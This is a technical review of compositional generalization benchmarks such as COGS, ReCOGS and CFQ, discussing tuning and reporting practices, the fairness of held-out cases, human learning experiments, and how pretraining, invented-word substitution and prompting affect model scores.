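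They propose that future datasets include both a validation set and a harder test set for generalization. For nesting, developers could tune models on sentences of depths 3 to 5 and test them on depths 6 to 12. For other kinds of generalization, they suggest creating several datasets that pose the same problem and reserving some for development and others for testing. Developers could then measure generalization during tuning without seeing the test data, though someone would have to decide which datasets pose the same problem.

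Conklin and colleagues tuned two settings of their method on a small sample of the COGS generalization set, then retrained the chosen models with new seeds before the final test so that they would not benefit from a lucky run. But the sample came from the same 21 cases as the test, so the settings could still suit those cases in particular. The ordinary models were not tuned this way and mostly used settings from earlier work, which gives the new method a small advantage in the comparison.

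Such differences can be hard to spot in a table of results. The highest score in the list by Wu and colleagues is 88 percent, for a model by Zheng and Lapata. According to a note under the table, the model's settings were tuned on data sampled from the generalization set. The tuning may not explain the high score, since the model also had pretrained weights, but Zheng and Lapata used information that others did not.

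The choice of tuning data depends on the claim. Researchers who want to show that a model can handle combinations nobody anticipated should keep all such combinations out of tuning, as Keysers and colleagues did. To show that an architecture cannot solve a task, they first need to search hard for settings that work. Tuning on a random split gives them little help with that search, which was a weakness of the original COGS experiments.

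### Reporting repeated runs

Papers should define the figure after a ±. Kim and Linzen use it for a standard deviation, Keysers and colleagues for a 95 percent confidence interval, and Conklin and colleagues for standard deviations on COGS and confidence intervals on SCAN. A standard deviation of 6 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval of ±7.4 with five runs and ±2.8 with 20.

*DISCOVER* (2026), which compares a method for choosing training examples for a model that handles text and images with random selection, is a good example of careful reporting. The paper fixed the seeds for its repeated runs in advance, reports every run, and separates the variation between runs from the error due to test items. With 10 percent of the data, the method scored higher than random selection in all three runs, by an average of 3.25 points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 4.4). The interval is this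 narrow with only three runs because the paper compared the two methods in matched pairs of runs, and the difference was similar in every pair. With 5 percent of the data, random selection scored higher in the original single run and the new method had the higher mean over three runs, but the scores varied too much to show which was better.

Conklin and colleagues also recommend comparing methods on the same seeds, because they found that some seeds gave better results under several training methods. This makes sense when the methods share an architecture, because each seed then produces the same initial weights for every method. Zhao and colleagues point out that when models differ in size, their initial weights from the same seed are not meaningfully related. Matching seeds therefore would not help much when comparing the COGS Transformer with the LSTMs.

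Papers should also report failed runs. Csordás and colleagues trained eight models for one setting on a length split of CFQ. Three collapsed to 0 percent, and the table gives the average of the other five, 74 percent, with a note about the failures. They traced the collapses to a high learning rate, and ten new runs with a slightly lower rate averaged 75 percent with no collapses. Another entry in the same table is 60 ± 34 percent. Four runs at 75 percent and one at 0 would give these figures, but so could other combinations, and readers need the individual scores to tell which occurred.

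## Whether the training data settle the right answer

Sequence-to-sequence models trained on the original COGS data score about 0 percent on sentences with modified subjects, and neither new seeds nor longer training has helped. Several researchers argue that this test is unfair because the training sentences give a learner no reason to prefer the intended interpretation. If they are right, the low scores are weaker evidence about the models' ability to generalize.

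### The fairness condition

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) calls a test fair if the training data are sufficient for the generalization it requires. Without that assurance, a failure could come from the model or from a gap in the data that no model could overcome.

"Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference" (Geiger et al., 2019) defines fairness using a deliberately simple learner. The learner receives the tree structure of every training example, with the correct value at every node, and memorizes each function's output for each input. Given a new example, it works up from the leaves and looks up each result. A training set is fair if this learner can then solve the whole task, which it always can if the training set includes every function applied to every possible input.

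Their illustration uses eight sentences of propositional logic, where T means true, F means false, ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ F | T ⇒ T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ ¬T |
| F ⇒ T | F ⇒ F |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |

The training sentences apply "not" to both truth values. Once the learner replaces ¬F with T and ¬T with F, these sentences also cover all four inputs to "implies". The training half of the sentences therefore determines the values of the other half. If "not" had never applied to F in training, the data would not determine the value of ¬F.

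Geiger and colleagues built a fair but very hard test in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their simple learner solved it perfectly, but four standard neural networks got only 47 to 54 percent right, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Two networks that process both sentences jointly along a shared tree reached 80 and 90 percent. Because the training data were sufficient to solve the task, the standard networks' low scores reflect a weakness in the networks.

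COGS does not meet the condition. Moisio and colleagues explain this with the rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase. In training, the rule applies to simple subjects such as "the cat", whose formulas all have the same shape. "The hedgehog" has that shape too, so it is a fair new subject. "The cat on the mat" has a more complex formula that the rule has never taken as input. The two nesting cases also fail the condition. Read literally, the condition would exclude even the lexical cases, because COGS gives formulas only for whole sentences and isolated words. Geiger and colleagues consider their own task unfair without the intermediate values. Critics of COGS therefore use a looser version and ask whether the training data favour the intended generalization over the alternatives.

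Geiger and colleagues define their condition as sufficient for fairness but also call it a "minimal requirement". Moisio and colleagues agree that it is sufficient but not that it is a minimal requirement, since a test that met it could never require structural generalization.

### What the COGS sentences leave open

Wu and colleagues think a learner could reasonably conclude from COGS that prepositional phrases modify only objects. Languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, and learners presumably discover some of these differences by noticing what they never hear. Wu and colleagues still consider generalization to modified subjects worth studying.

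Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, go further and call the case ill-posed. They compare it to English adjectives. Most adjectives can follow "is" or precede a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but "asleep" can't precede a noun, since "the asleep cat" is ungrammatical. Someone who has heard a new adjective only after "is" can't tell whether it can also precede a noun. Similarly, someone who has heard "on the plate" only in objects can't tell whether it can also appear in subjects.

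The analogy is limited because English speakers reject "the asleep cat" but understand it at once. The task in COGS is to give a sentence's meaning, and a learner could decide that subjects never take modifiers and still work out what a modified subject would mean.

The training data also leave open how to identify a verb's subject, which directly affects meaning. No subject in them has a modifier, so the noun closest before an active verb is always its subject. The data therefore fit both a rule that selects the main noun of the subject phrase and one that selects the nearest noun. The nearest-noun errors that Bruns found may come from the second rule, which was correct throughout the Transformer's training.

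### Why names are easier

Jabbar and colleagues trained Wu and colleagues' Transformer from scratch and compared its scores on modified subjects with its scores on the cases in which "Paula" occurs in training only as an isolated word. In COGS, it scored 98 percent on the "Paula" cases and 0 percent on modified subjects. In ReCOGS, the scores were 92 and 1 percent.

Their explanation is that "Paula" requires only one inference. The model has to recognize that "Paula" is a name, and other names already appear as both subjects and objects. In ReCOGS, the isolated word has the formula `LAMBDA a . Paula ( a )`, which looks like the formula of every other name. To test whether this resemblance matters, they replaced it with one shaped like the formula of an intransitive verb:

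`LAMBDA a . LAMBDA e . Paula ( e ) AND theme ( e , a )`

Two further experiments kept the normal formula, but one removed every training sentence with a name as subject, and the other removed every training sentence with a name as object.

| Training data | "Paula" as subject | "Paula" as object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReCOGS | 92% | 81% |
| Verb-like formula for "Paula" | 3% | 19% |
| No names as subjects | 22% | 40% |
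| No names as objects | 85% | 62% |

The verb-like formula nearly eliminated the model's ability to use "Paula" as a subject. It also made the model's internal vector for "Paula" less like those of other names: their average cosine similarity fell from 0.068 to 0.009. The resemblance between formulas therefore matters a great deal, but the new formula both removes that clue and gives the model false evidence that "Paula" is a kind of verb.

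The third row supports the claim that models struggle when a whole category is missing from a position, as modified phrases are missing from subjects in COGS. The last row is evidence against it. No name occurred as an object in that training set, yet the model got 62 percent of the sentences with "Paula" as an object right. Common nouns still occurred as objects, and ReCOGS gives them formulas of the same shape as names, so the model may have generalized from them. A missing category apparently doesn't rule out generalization when a similar category fills the position.

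Jabbar and colleagues cannot explain why accuracy on "Paula" as an object fell more when named subjects were removed from training than when named objects were. One possible reason is that test sentences such as "James rolled Paula" also have a name as their subject, which would be a second new combination. They also don't report how much the results varied between runs. Wu and colleagues, using the same architecture with different training settings, averaged 87 and 50 percent on these two cases in ReCOGS. The fall from 92 to 3 percent is too large to doubt, but the change from 81 to 62 could easily depend on the settings or the random seed.

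In another experiment, Jabbar and colleagues tested what a model learns from the sentences alone by training a small, randomly initialized network to fill in missing words in ReCOGS sentences. They hid the preposition in sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table" and "The cake on the table burned" and measured the network's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the preposition it ranked highest. Average surprisal was 0.89 for modified objects and 5.35 for modified subjects. The network had learned that a preposition is very unlikely after a subject, which is true of its training data. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is syntactic. They acknowledge a conflict with Yao and Koller (2022), who found signs that the encoder represents the withheld structure and that the decoder fails to use it.

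### Supplying the missing evidence

If models fail on modified subjects because of the training data, better data should fix the failure. Jabbar and colleagues added training sentences in which a phrase with "beside" modifies the subject, but still used phrases with "in" and "on" to modify only objects. Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4 to 87 percent. Even if a third of the test sentences used "beside" and the model got all of those right, it must have got about 80 percent of the sentences with "in" or "on" right.

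Moisio and colleagues object that this turns a structural case into a lexical one. The model now sees modified subjects in training and only has to extend them to two more prepositions. The experiment was designed to do this, putting "in" and "on" in the same situation as "Paula". It shows that the Transformer can interpret modified subjects when it has direct evidence that they exist, but it doesn't rule out that a learner without such evidence could have good reason to expect them.

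A pretrained model also has evidence from text outside the benchmark. Jabbar and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, on ReCOGS. It scored 76 percent on modified subjects, and 96 and 91 percent on "Paula" as subject and object. They attribute the improvement to the many modified subjects in ordinary English text. This can't be the whole explanation, because T5 scored 0 percent on modified subjects with the original COGS formulas, whose variable names create a separate difficulty. T5's knowledge of English seems to have helped only once the notation and training examples allowed the model to use it. Pretraining may also expose a model to withheld words, but that matters less for modified subjects because the words are already familiar.

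Moisio and colleagues looked for less direct evidence by returning to Wu and colleagues' experiment with participial phrases ("A leaf painting the spaceship froze"). When these phrases had their own label and occurred in both subjects and objects in the training set, the Transformer scored 32 percent on subjects with prepositional phrases. When they occurred only in subjects, it scored 0.2 percent. Both training sets put modifiers and low variable numbers in subjects, so neither feature can account for the difference.

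Their explanation is that a phrase that occurs in both positions helps the model infer that subjects and objects belong to one category, the noun phrase. They call the number of constructions that can form a category its type diversity. COGS has only three for noun phrases: names, simple nouns with a determiner, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. Adding constructions such as adjectives and relative clauses to their own version of COGS also raised accuracy, whereas adding 60 percent more sentences of the existing kinds left accuracy at about 2 percent.

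This is the best evidence against calling the case ill-posed, because the participial phrases give the model no examples of a prepositional phrase in a subject. The evidence is modest, since the standard deviation around the 32 percent is 17.6 points and most answers were still wrong. But it suggests that training data can favour the intended generalization to varying degrees, and that the original COGS data hardly favour it.

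### The argument from human learning

Kim and Linzen included the case because they think children learn a general rule for modifiers without hearing them in every position. In a collection of speech to children, they found 13 declarative sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject and over 100 with one in the object. The children also heard many fragments, such as "a disk from a game". So the children had a little of the evidence that COGS removes completely, and Kim and Linzen left open whether people could learn the rule without it.

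Kim and Smolensky (2024) tested this in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language* by teaching English-speaking adults a language with eight invented words: five nouns for shapes, two verbs and one adjective. Its word order is verb, subject, object, and the adjective follows its noun, so learners can't copy English word order.

In the training phase, participants watched 20 short videos and guessed the sentence for each one. If they were wrong, they saw the correct answer and had to type it before continuing. The adjective modified only objects in the training sentences. In the test phase, participants described 14 videos without feedback. Five were repeats from training, five required new sentences with familiar structures, and four required an adjective on the subject. Two of those four also required an adjective on the object. Kim and Smolensky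 analysed only the participants who got all five repeats right.

In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". English also allows "the blue star" as a subject, so participants might have relied on their native language. In the second experiment, the adjective described a shape that cracks when it hits another shape or is hit by one. Kim and Smolensky chose this meaning because English treats results differently for subjects and objects. "The man wiped the table clean" means that the table became clean, but "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted the man.

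| | "Blue" | "Cracked as a result" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with complete data | 68 | 112 |
| Participants who got all repeats right | 26 | 55 |
| Correct answers, familiar structures | 98% | 94% |
| Correct answers, modified subjects | 88% | 68% |

In the first experiment, 22 of the 26 successful learners put the adjective on the subject in every sentence that needed it. In the second, just under half did so every time, another 21 did so at least once, and seven never did. Those seven followed the rival rule that only objects take modifiers. Kim and Smolensky conclude that people tend to extend modifiers to new positions, and that it is fair to expect the same of a model meant to generalize as people do.

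The first result is clear, but it describes a selected group, since most participants did not learn the training items perfectly. The second is weaker because the success rate differed significantly between the two lists that assigned words to meanings, and because the statistical test treated each person's four answers as if they came from four people. Neither experiment used prepositional phrases. In pilot studies that did, only 10 percent of participants learned the language.

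Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults come to such an experiment "in a highly pretrained state". Adults already know a language and can learn quickly from a few examples, while a Transformer trained from scratch on COGS has neither advantage. Jabbar and colleagues also doubt that English worked against the participants in the second experiment, because someone who attached the adjective to the subject may have meant "The broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English.

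The second reply is convincing. When Kim and Smolensky asked participants what the word meant, many answered "broken" or "break". Kim and Smolensky warn against inferring a grammatical structure from such answers, but the answers fit Jabbar and colleagues' reading at least as well as Kim and Smolensky's. The first reply limits what the study can show about models, but it doesn't undermine the behavioural finding that most successful learners chose to generalize when the data were ambiguous. That finding holds whether the preference came from English or from something more basic. Jabbar and colleagues consider it too early to say whether models generalize like people.

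### Ambiguity as a test of inductive bias

Kim and Smolensky treat the ambiguity as the purpose of the test, because researchers can observe a learner's inductive bias only if the data are consistent with more than one generalization. Studies of human learning use the same method under the name "poverty of the stimulus". Kim and Smolensky add that a finite set of examples never singles out one hypothesis unless something restricts the alternatives. Every generalization test would therefore be unfair if ambiguity alone made a test unfair.

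Such a test still needs an independent reason to count one answer as correct. For a model of human cognition, the reason is that people give that answer, which is why the artificial-language study matters. For a practical system, it is enough that English speakers use modified subjects and mean something definite by them. Kim and Smolensky also argue that a preference for the right answer is most useful when training data are scarce, because small datasets often don't settle questions like this one.

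A zero on an ambiguous test shows less than a zero on a fair one. In Geiger and colleagues' task, a network that failed had all the information it needed but could not combine it. On modified subjects, a zero means that the model, trained in this way on these sentences, does not arrive at the intended rule. It is not evidence that the architecture cannot represent the rule, since the same Transformer scored 87 percent after seeing subjects with "beside". Kim likewise limits her conclusion to the learning biases of the models she tested, rather than their architectures in general.

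Wei's learned-rule system also failed on modified subjects, the only COGS case it got wrong, so the problem isn't unique to sequence-to-sequence models. Even a thoroughly compositional learner can lack a rule for a combination it has never seen.

A model's bias can be hard to change. Kim first trained Transformers and LSTMs on other tasks, including one that labels each word with how it combines with its neighbours and one that translates a sentence word by word. She hoped the labelling task would help with new structures, but no combination of model and task got more than 2.4 percent of the structural sentences right.

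Jabbar and colleagues suggest letting researchers build a bias into the model where the training data are ambiguous, such as the assumption that subjects and objects are both noun phrases. The AM parser and LeAR already have structural assumptions of this kind. Jabbar and colleagues also want benchmark designers to publish a possible route from the training data to each intended generalization, which would make failures easier to interpret. But once researchers build in an assumption, success shows that the assumption works and no longer shows how the model would have generalized without it.

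### The assumptions each case requires

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, examined the COGS data without training a model. They gave each word an address, its path through the logical form. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", "cake" has the address `theme` and "plate" has `theme.nmod_on`. They counted a test sentence as covered if its set of addresses matched that of a training sentence and each of its words appeared at the same address somewhere in the training data.

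They then ignored certain distinctions and measured how many more sentences became covered. The first step kept only the last part of each address, so the theme of an embedded clause counted as an ordinary theme. The second also treated agents, themes and recipients as one role. The third treated all words of the same broad class as interchangeable.

| Cases | No distinctions dropped | Last part of address only | Roles merged too | Word classes merged too |
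|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in an alternative construction (6) | 88–90% | 89–91% | 89–91% | 100% |
| Noun in a new role (7) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Word seen only in isolation (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nested clauses | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modified subjects | 3% | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| Nested prepositional phrases | 0% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Covering "hedgehog" as an object requires merging agents and themes, which also raises the figure for modified subjects from 60 to 92 percent. The COGS data support the merger for single nouns, since many occur in both roles. Much of the disagreement about fairness is over whether evidence about single nouns should also count as evidence about longer phrases. Maeda and colleagues don't settle this, because they chose by hand which distinctions to drop and did not ask whether the data justify dropping them.

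Their measure is also more lenient than COGS itself. Once only the last part of an address remains, a phrase such as "on the mat" is no longer tied to a particular noun, so coverage can't distinguish "A cat on the mat ate a cake" from "A cat ate a cake on the mat." Because the addresses come from logical forms, which are the same for active and passive sentences, the six verb cases look almost fully covered from the start, although the original Transformer's accuracy on them ranged from 38 to 99 percent.

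Nested prepositional phrases reach 98.5 percent only with a much coarser scheme that also merges "in", "on" and "beside". That scheme leaves only two sentence patterns in the training set, and Maeda and colleagues reject it because it would allow combinations that English does not.

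## What happens when the model is pretrained

COGS withholds "hedgehog" as an object, but a pretrained model has almost certainly seen it in that role many times. T5, for example, was trained to fill in missing stretches of text in C4, a huge collection of web pages, before fine-tuning on COGS. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that this breaks the benchmark's design because the model may have already seen the word in the withheld role, and has seen it far more often than the single exposure example allows.

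They compare the problem to the wug test, in which Jean Berko (1958) asked children for the plural of invented words such as "wug". A child who answers "wugs" must have applied a rule. If the test had used "slug" instead, the child could have remembered hearing "slugs".

If web pages contain the word "hedgehog" but no COGS formulas, the gap is still there when a pretrained model learns the task. Kim and colleagues argue that the test then measures how well the model adapts to a new task. COGS was meant to test systematicity, which requires that the learner has no other evidence about the withheld sentences. Both abilities are worth measuring, but an ordinary COGS score from a pretrained model is evidence only about adaptation.

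### Words, structures and the benchmark itself

Exposure to words during pretraining affects the 18 lexical cases, and researchers can control it by replacing the withheld words with invented ones. Exposure to structures is much harder to control. Ordinary text is full of modified subjects such as "the cat on the mat", and withholding deeper nesting would require removing every sentence with three or more nested prepositional phrases from the pretraining text and training the model again. Kim and colleagues think that nesting of depth six or more is probably absent from that text, but they call this speculative.

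So far, seeing the structures that COGS holds out of training during pretraining has not helped T5 much with the original COGS formulas, though it may have helped on ReCOGS. Four pretrained versions, the largest with 11 billion parameters, got between 0 and 5 percent of the structural sentences right, although three of them got 96 or 97 percent of the lexical ones. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites similar results for other models, with scores near 90 percent on lexical cases and near 0 on structural ones. With variable-free formulas, the scores were above 95 and 10 percent.

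The third possibility is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included the benchmark itself. CFQ has been public since 2019 and COGS since 2020, including the test sentences and their answers. A model pretrained on web pages or public code collected later may have memorized some of them. Replacing the withheld words offers some protection here too, because a memorized formula would contain the original word instead of its replacement.

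### Replacing the withheld words

Kim and colleagues replaced the withheld words in two ways, changing both the sentence and the formula each time. In the first, they used random strings, so "Emma liked the hedgehog" became "Emma liked the bahufowu". They generated the strings either from any letters or by alternating consonants and vowels, and searched C4 to make sure that none occurred there. T5 breaks an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces already in its vocabulary. In the second, they added a new symbol to the vocabulary for each of the 21 withheld words. They tried three ways of choosing the starting value of each symbol's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model.

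They also wrote 12,000 test sentences that use the withheld words only in roles already shown in training, such as "The bahufowu ate the donut" after "The bahufowu ate the cake". These sentences measure how hard the word itself is when its role is not new. The table gives the mean accuracy of T5-base over five runs.

| Withheld words | Generalization set | Lexical cases only | Same words in familiar roles |
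|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Random letters, 15–29 | 68.1% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Random letters, 7–14 | 69.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Consonants and vowels, 15–29 | 69.0% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
| Consonants and vowels, 7–14 | 64.2% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
| New symbol, random embedding | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New symbol, average embedding | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| New symbol, unused embedding | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

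Accuracy on the in-distribution test set stayed above 99 percent throughout. On the generalization set, accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points with the strings and by 51 to 77 points with the new symbols. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

The last column complicates this conclusion for the strings, because T5 did no worse when "bahufowu" appeared in a new role than when it appeared in a familiar one. Differences of a few points mean little, since the two sets contain different mixtures of words and sentences, but there is no sign that the new role made the task harder. T5 instead lost some of its ability to learn a word from one example. This supports the complaint that pretraining gives a model too many exposures to each word, but it does not show that T5 originally succeeded because it had seen "hedgehog" as an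 object.

For new symbols with a random embedding, T5 got 79 percent right in familiar roles but only 37 percent in new ones, so the change of role did matter.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with strings on more models, including some trained from scratch.

| Model | Original words | Consonant-vowel strings | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
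| T5, pretrained | 82.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| BART, pretrained | 78.6% | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 56.1% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
| LSTM, one direction, from scratch | 21.3% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| LSTM, both directions, from scratch | 14.8% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

T5 led the Transformer by 27 points with English words but trailed it by 8 or 9 when strings replaced them. The ranking also reversed on SCAN's "turn left" split, where T5 fell from 70 percent to 20 or below while the Transformer stayed between 60 and 65. On a random split of GeoQuery, where no combinations are withheld on purpose, T5 lost less than 4 points.

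T5's loss on COGS is about twice as large here as in the original experiment. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned for 300,000 steps on the altered data, compared with 60,000 on the original, and checked that the model had learned every exposure example. That may explain part of the difference, but nobody has tested it.

The exact-match scores above ignore spacing, because T5's software puts spaces in slightly different places from the reference formulas. When Sun and colleagues compared the raw text, T5 scored 0 percent on all of COGS, including the in-distribution test set.

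### Are strange words a handicap in themselves?

Models trained from scratch usually treat each word as a single symbol with a random starting vector, so "bahufowu" is just another label for the same thing. Their stable scores confirm that the altered datasets are sound, but don't show whether the pretrained models lost an unfair advantage or gained a new difficulty, such as having to spell out an odd string piece by piece.

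Strings of 15 to 29 letters were not much harder than strings of 7 to 14, as they should have been if copying the pieces were the main problem. This is some evidence against the spelling explanation. A better control would be to train T5 from scratch on the strings, divided into the same pieces, which neither study did.

There is much stronger evidence that the new symbols handicap a pretrained model. Kim and colleagues also ran that experiment on T5-small with varying amounts of pretraining. The model got 75 percent of the generalization set right with no pretraining and 28 percent with full pretraining. Neither version had seen the new symbols before fine-tuning, so the loss of earlier exposure can't explain the gap.

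A likelier explanation is that the new symbols' vectors may not fit a pretrained network, whose weights have already adapted to thousands of existing vectors. This differs from training from scratch, where all the vectors develop together. About 97 percent of T5-base's outputs on the lexical cases contained at least one new symbol, so the model can produce them, but it uses them wrongly. The 51-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much earlier exposure had raised the original score.

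Kim and colleagues also conclude that T5 does not work like a system that applies rules to symbols, and this objection does not undermine that conclusion. Such a system would score the same whatever vector a symbol started with, as long as it had learned the exposure examples. T5 had learned them perfectly but still scored from 6 to 69 percent depending on the replacement. They also suggest that more pretraining makes the problem worse, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. Accuracy was 75 percent with no pretraining, 52 percent with 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 79 percent with 100 million, and 72 percent with a billion. The drop to 28 percent comes from a single model, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens and also learned from C4, while the others learned from Wikipedia.

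Invented strings are the fairer test for most purposes. They resemble the made-up words used in experiments with children, and they are closer to the unfamiliar names that users give a deployed model. They lowered scores by 14 to 19 points in one study and by 33 to 35 points for T5 in the other. These losses are probably upper limits on how much familiar words help, because they include any difficulty the strings themselves add.

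### Pretraining on other languages and on code

If pretraining helps mainly by exposing the model to English words in many roles, a model pretrained on no English should not benefit. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fine-tuned models with very different pretraining histories on COGS. The last column gives each architecture's score without pretraining.

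| Pretraining | COGS, pretrained | COGS, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English web text (T5-base) | 83.3% | 32.3% |
| Text in 101 languages, under 5% English (mT5-base) | 83.4% | – |
| German-to-French translation | 83.4% | 62.7% |
| Mostly program code (CodeT5-base) | 82.6% | – |
| Protein sequences (T5-base architecture) | 16.1% | 32.3% |

The German-to-French model is the most informative case because it was pretrained on no English text, yet it matched T5. Orhan takes this as evidence against Furrer and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining mainly teaches a model which English words can replace one another. Whatever transfers must be more general, and may include something as nonspecific as a better scale for the model's embeddings.

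The scores are nearly identical partly because of how COGS computes its average. A model that solved every lexical case without solving any other cases would score 85.7 percent. T5-base is already close to that at 83.3 percent, and the other models may have stopped at the same limit. The table therefore shows that several kinds of pretraining are enough to solve most lexical cases, but it can't show that they are equally good.

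Pretraining is not necessary for this either. The 51-point gain for T5-base looks large because such a big model is hard to train from scratch on COGS. Orhan found that the problem was even worse with 3 billion parameters, where the score without pretraining was 15.5 percent. Csordás and colleagues reached 81 percent with a small Transformer and better training settings. Bruns describes a meta-learning method by Lake and Baroni (2023) that scored over 99 percent on the lexical cases with a three-layer Transformer, but 0 percent on the structural ones.

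These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that T5 needs to know the word "hedgehog". All the English words in COGS may be about equally unfamiliar to a German-to-French model, so the withheld ones do not stand out, whereas T5 sees 21 invented strings among hundreds of familiar words. If so, part of the drop in accuracy in the string experiments comes from the contrast between invented and familiar words.

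Orhan takes the protein model's failure as a sign that the pretraining material must resemble the task to some degree. But that model also had to learn new embeddings for every English token during fine-tuning, while its other weights came from pretraining. T5 had trouble with the same arrangement in the new-symbol experiment, so the protein model's failure may be due as much to mismatched embeddings as to the protein data.

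### From fine-tuned T5 to prompted models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using the benchmark's training set, while prompting leaves the weights alone and puts worked examples in the input. Scores with both methods depend heavily on the form of the output. On the MCD splits of CFQ, T5 with 3 billion parameters averaged 49.5 percent when it wrote ordinary SPARQL and 83.9 percent when it wrote an intermediate form that groups related clauses and that a program can convert back to SPARQL. The intermediate form added 34 points, more than twice the 15 points gained by moving from T5-base to this larger model.

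In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters to test whether size alone would solve the problem. Larger models did little better or even worse on compositional splits, except on CFQ. They also prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with the training examples most similar to each test sentence. PaLM scored at most 65 percent on variable-free COGS and 8 percent on the MCD splits. When they chose the examples using the correct answer, which a real user could not do, the scores rose only to 69 and 22 percent.

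Some of PaLM's errors were in notation. It confused the different forms that COGS requires for "a boy", "the boy" and "James", which lowered its score by 29 points even though the prompts contained many examples of each. On a random split of CFQ it got no more than 58 percent right, so it had trouble learning the query language from examples even without new combinations. Qiu and colleagues ran each test only once, on samples of about 1,000 sentences.

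In the same year, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, got 95.0 percent on the MCD splits and 99.2 percent on COGS by prompting Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on code. Their method has three stages:

1. A series of prompts has the model parse the sentence, identifying clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in turn. The result is a tree of simpler questions.
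2. A program compares this tree with the trees of stored training examples and picks those that cover as many of its parts as possible.
3. The model translates the simpler questions in order of complexity. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next, until the model reaches the full sentence.

For CFQ, the store held 1,000 randomly chosen training examples per split, about 1 percent of the training set, and each question got between 4 and 35 of them. For COGS, Drozdov and colleagues selected 89 examples by hand to cover each type of verb phrase and the verbs whose subject can be an agent or a theme. Each sentence got one to three of these, plus a fixed set of 28.

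They also simplified the output. In CFQ, they replaced 52 of Freebase's long relation names with readable ones such as `art_directed`, removed redundant clauses and sorted the remaining clauses before scoring. Under the same rules, a fine-tuned T5-base scored within 1 or 2 points of its published results, so these changes do not make the test easier for every model. In COGS, they used variable-free formulas and added any missing closing brackets. T5-base already scores 89.8 percent in that format.

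The 99.2 percent score on COGS reflects the whole system, including its designers' knowledge of the task. For example, some COGS sentences have 12 nested clauses, and the system handles them by applying one prompt repeatedly, removing the outermost clause each time. Because this repetition is built into the procedure, the model doesn't have to generalize to deeper nesting than its examples contain.

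Drozdov and colleagues consider contamination unlikely to matter, because plain prompting did worse and because the simpler questions in the middle stages were certain to be new. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, plain examples gave 80.8 percent, examples with written-out reasoning 87.2 percent, and the full method 94.4 percent. Decomposition thus added about 14 points, but even plain examples scored far above PaLM's 8 percent average on the three splits. Earlier exposure to CFQ could have contributed to that higher score, as could the readable relation names, the choice of examples, a vote over 16 outputs and the model itself.

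### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The most recent published comparison on both datasets is by Fu and Liu, from May 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two openly available models from 2024, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the reference answer symbol by symbol. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated eight complete answers to each training sentence, received a reward for each, and became more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. The simplest version gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

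The table lists these results with the earlier ones. The reinforcement learning rows use the exact-match reward, and the CFQ columns give the mean of the three MCD splits.

| Model and method | COGS, original formulas | COGS, variable-free | CFQ, original queries | CFQ, simplified queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 89.8% | 34.6% | – |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 84.1% | – | 49.5% | 83.9% |
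| PaLM-540B, prompted | – | 65.0% | 8.0% | – |
| Codex, prompted with decomposition | – | 99.2% | – | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 81.1% | – | 81.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 83.9% | – | 83.1% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 82.1% | – | 78.7% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 83.2% | – | 80.5% | – |

On CFQ with its original queries, fine-tuned models have improved by more than 30 points since T5-3B. On COGS with its original formulas, they have not improved since 2021, and every score in that column is still below 85.7 percent. Fu and Liu give only the overall COGS score, so it is unknown whether the newer models get any structural sentences right.

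Reinforcement learning raised the scores in the table by 1 to 3 points. A more detailed reward, with separate credit for the right symbols and the right structure, worked about as well. All figures are means of three runs, reported without a measure of spread, so the smaller gains may be noise.

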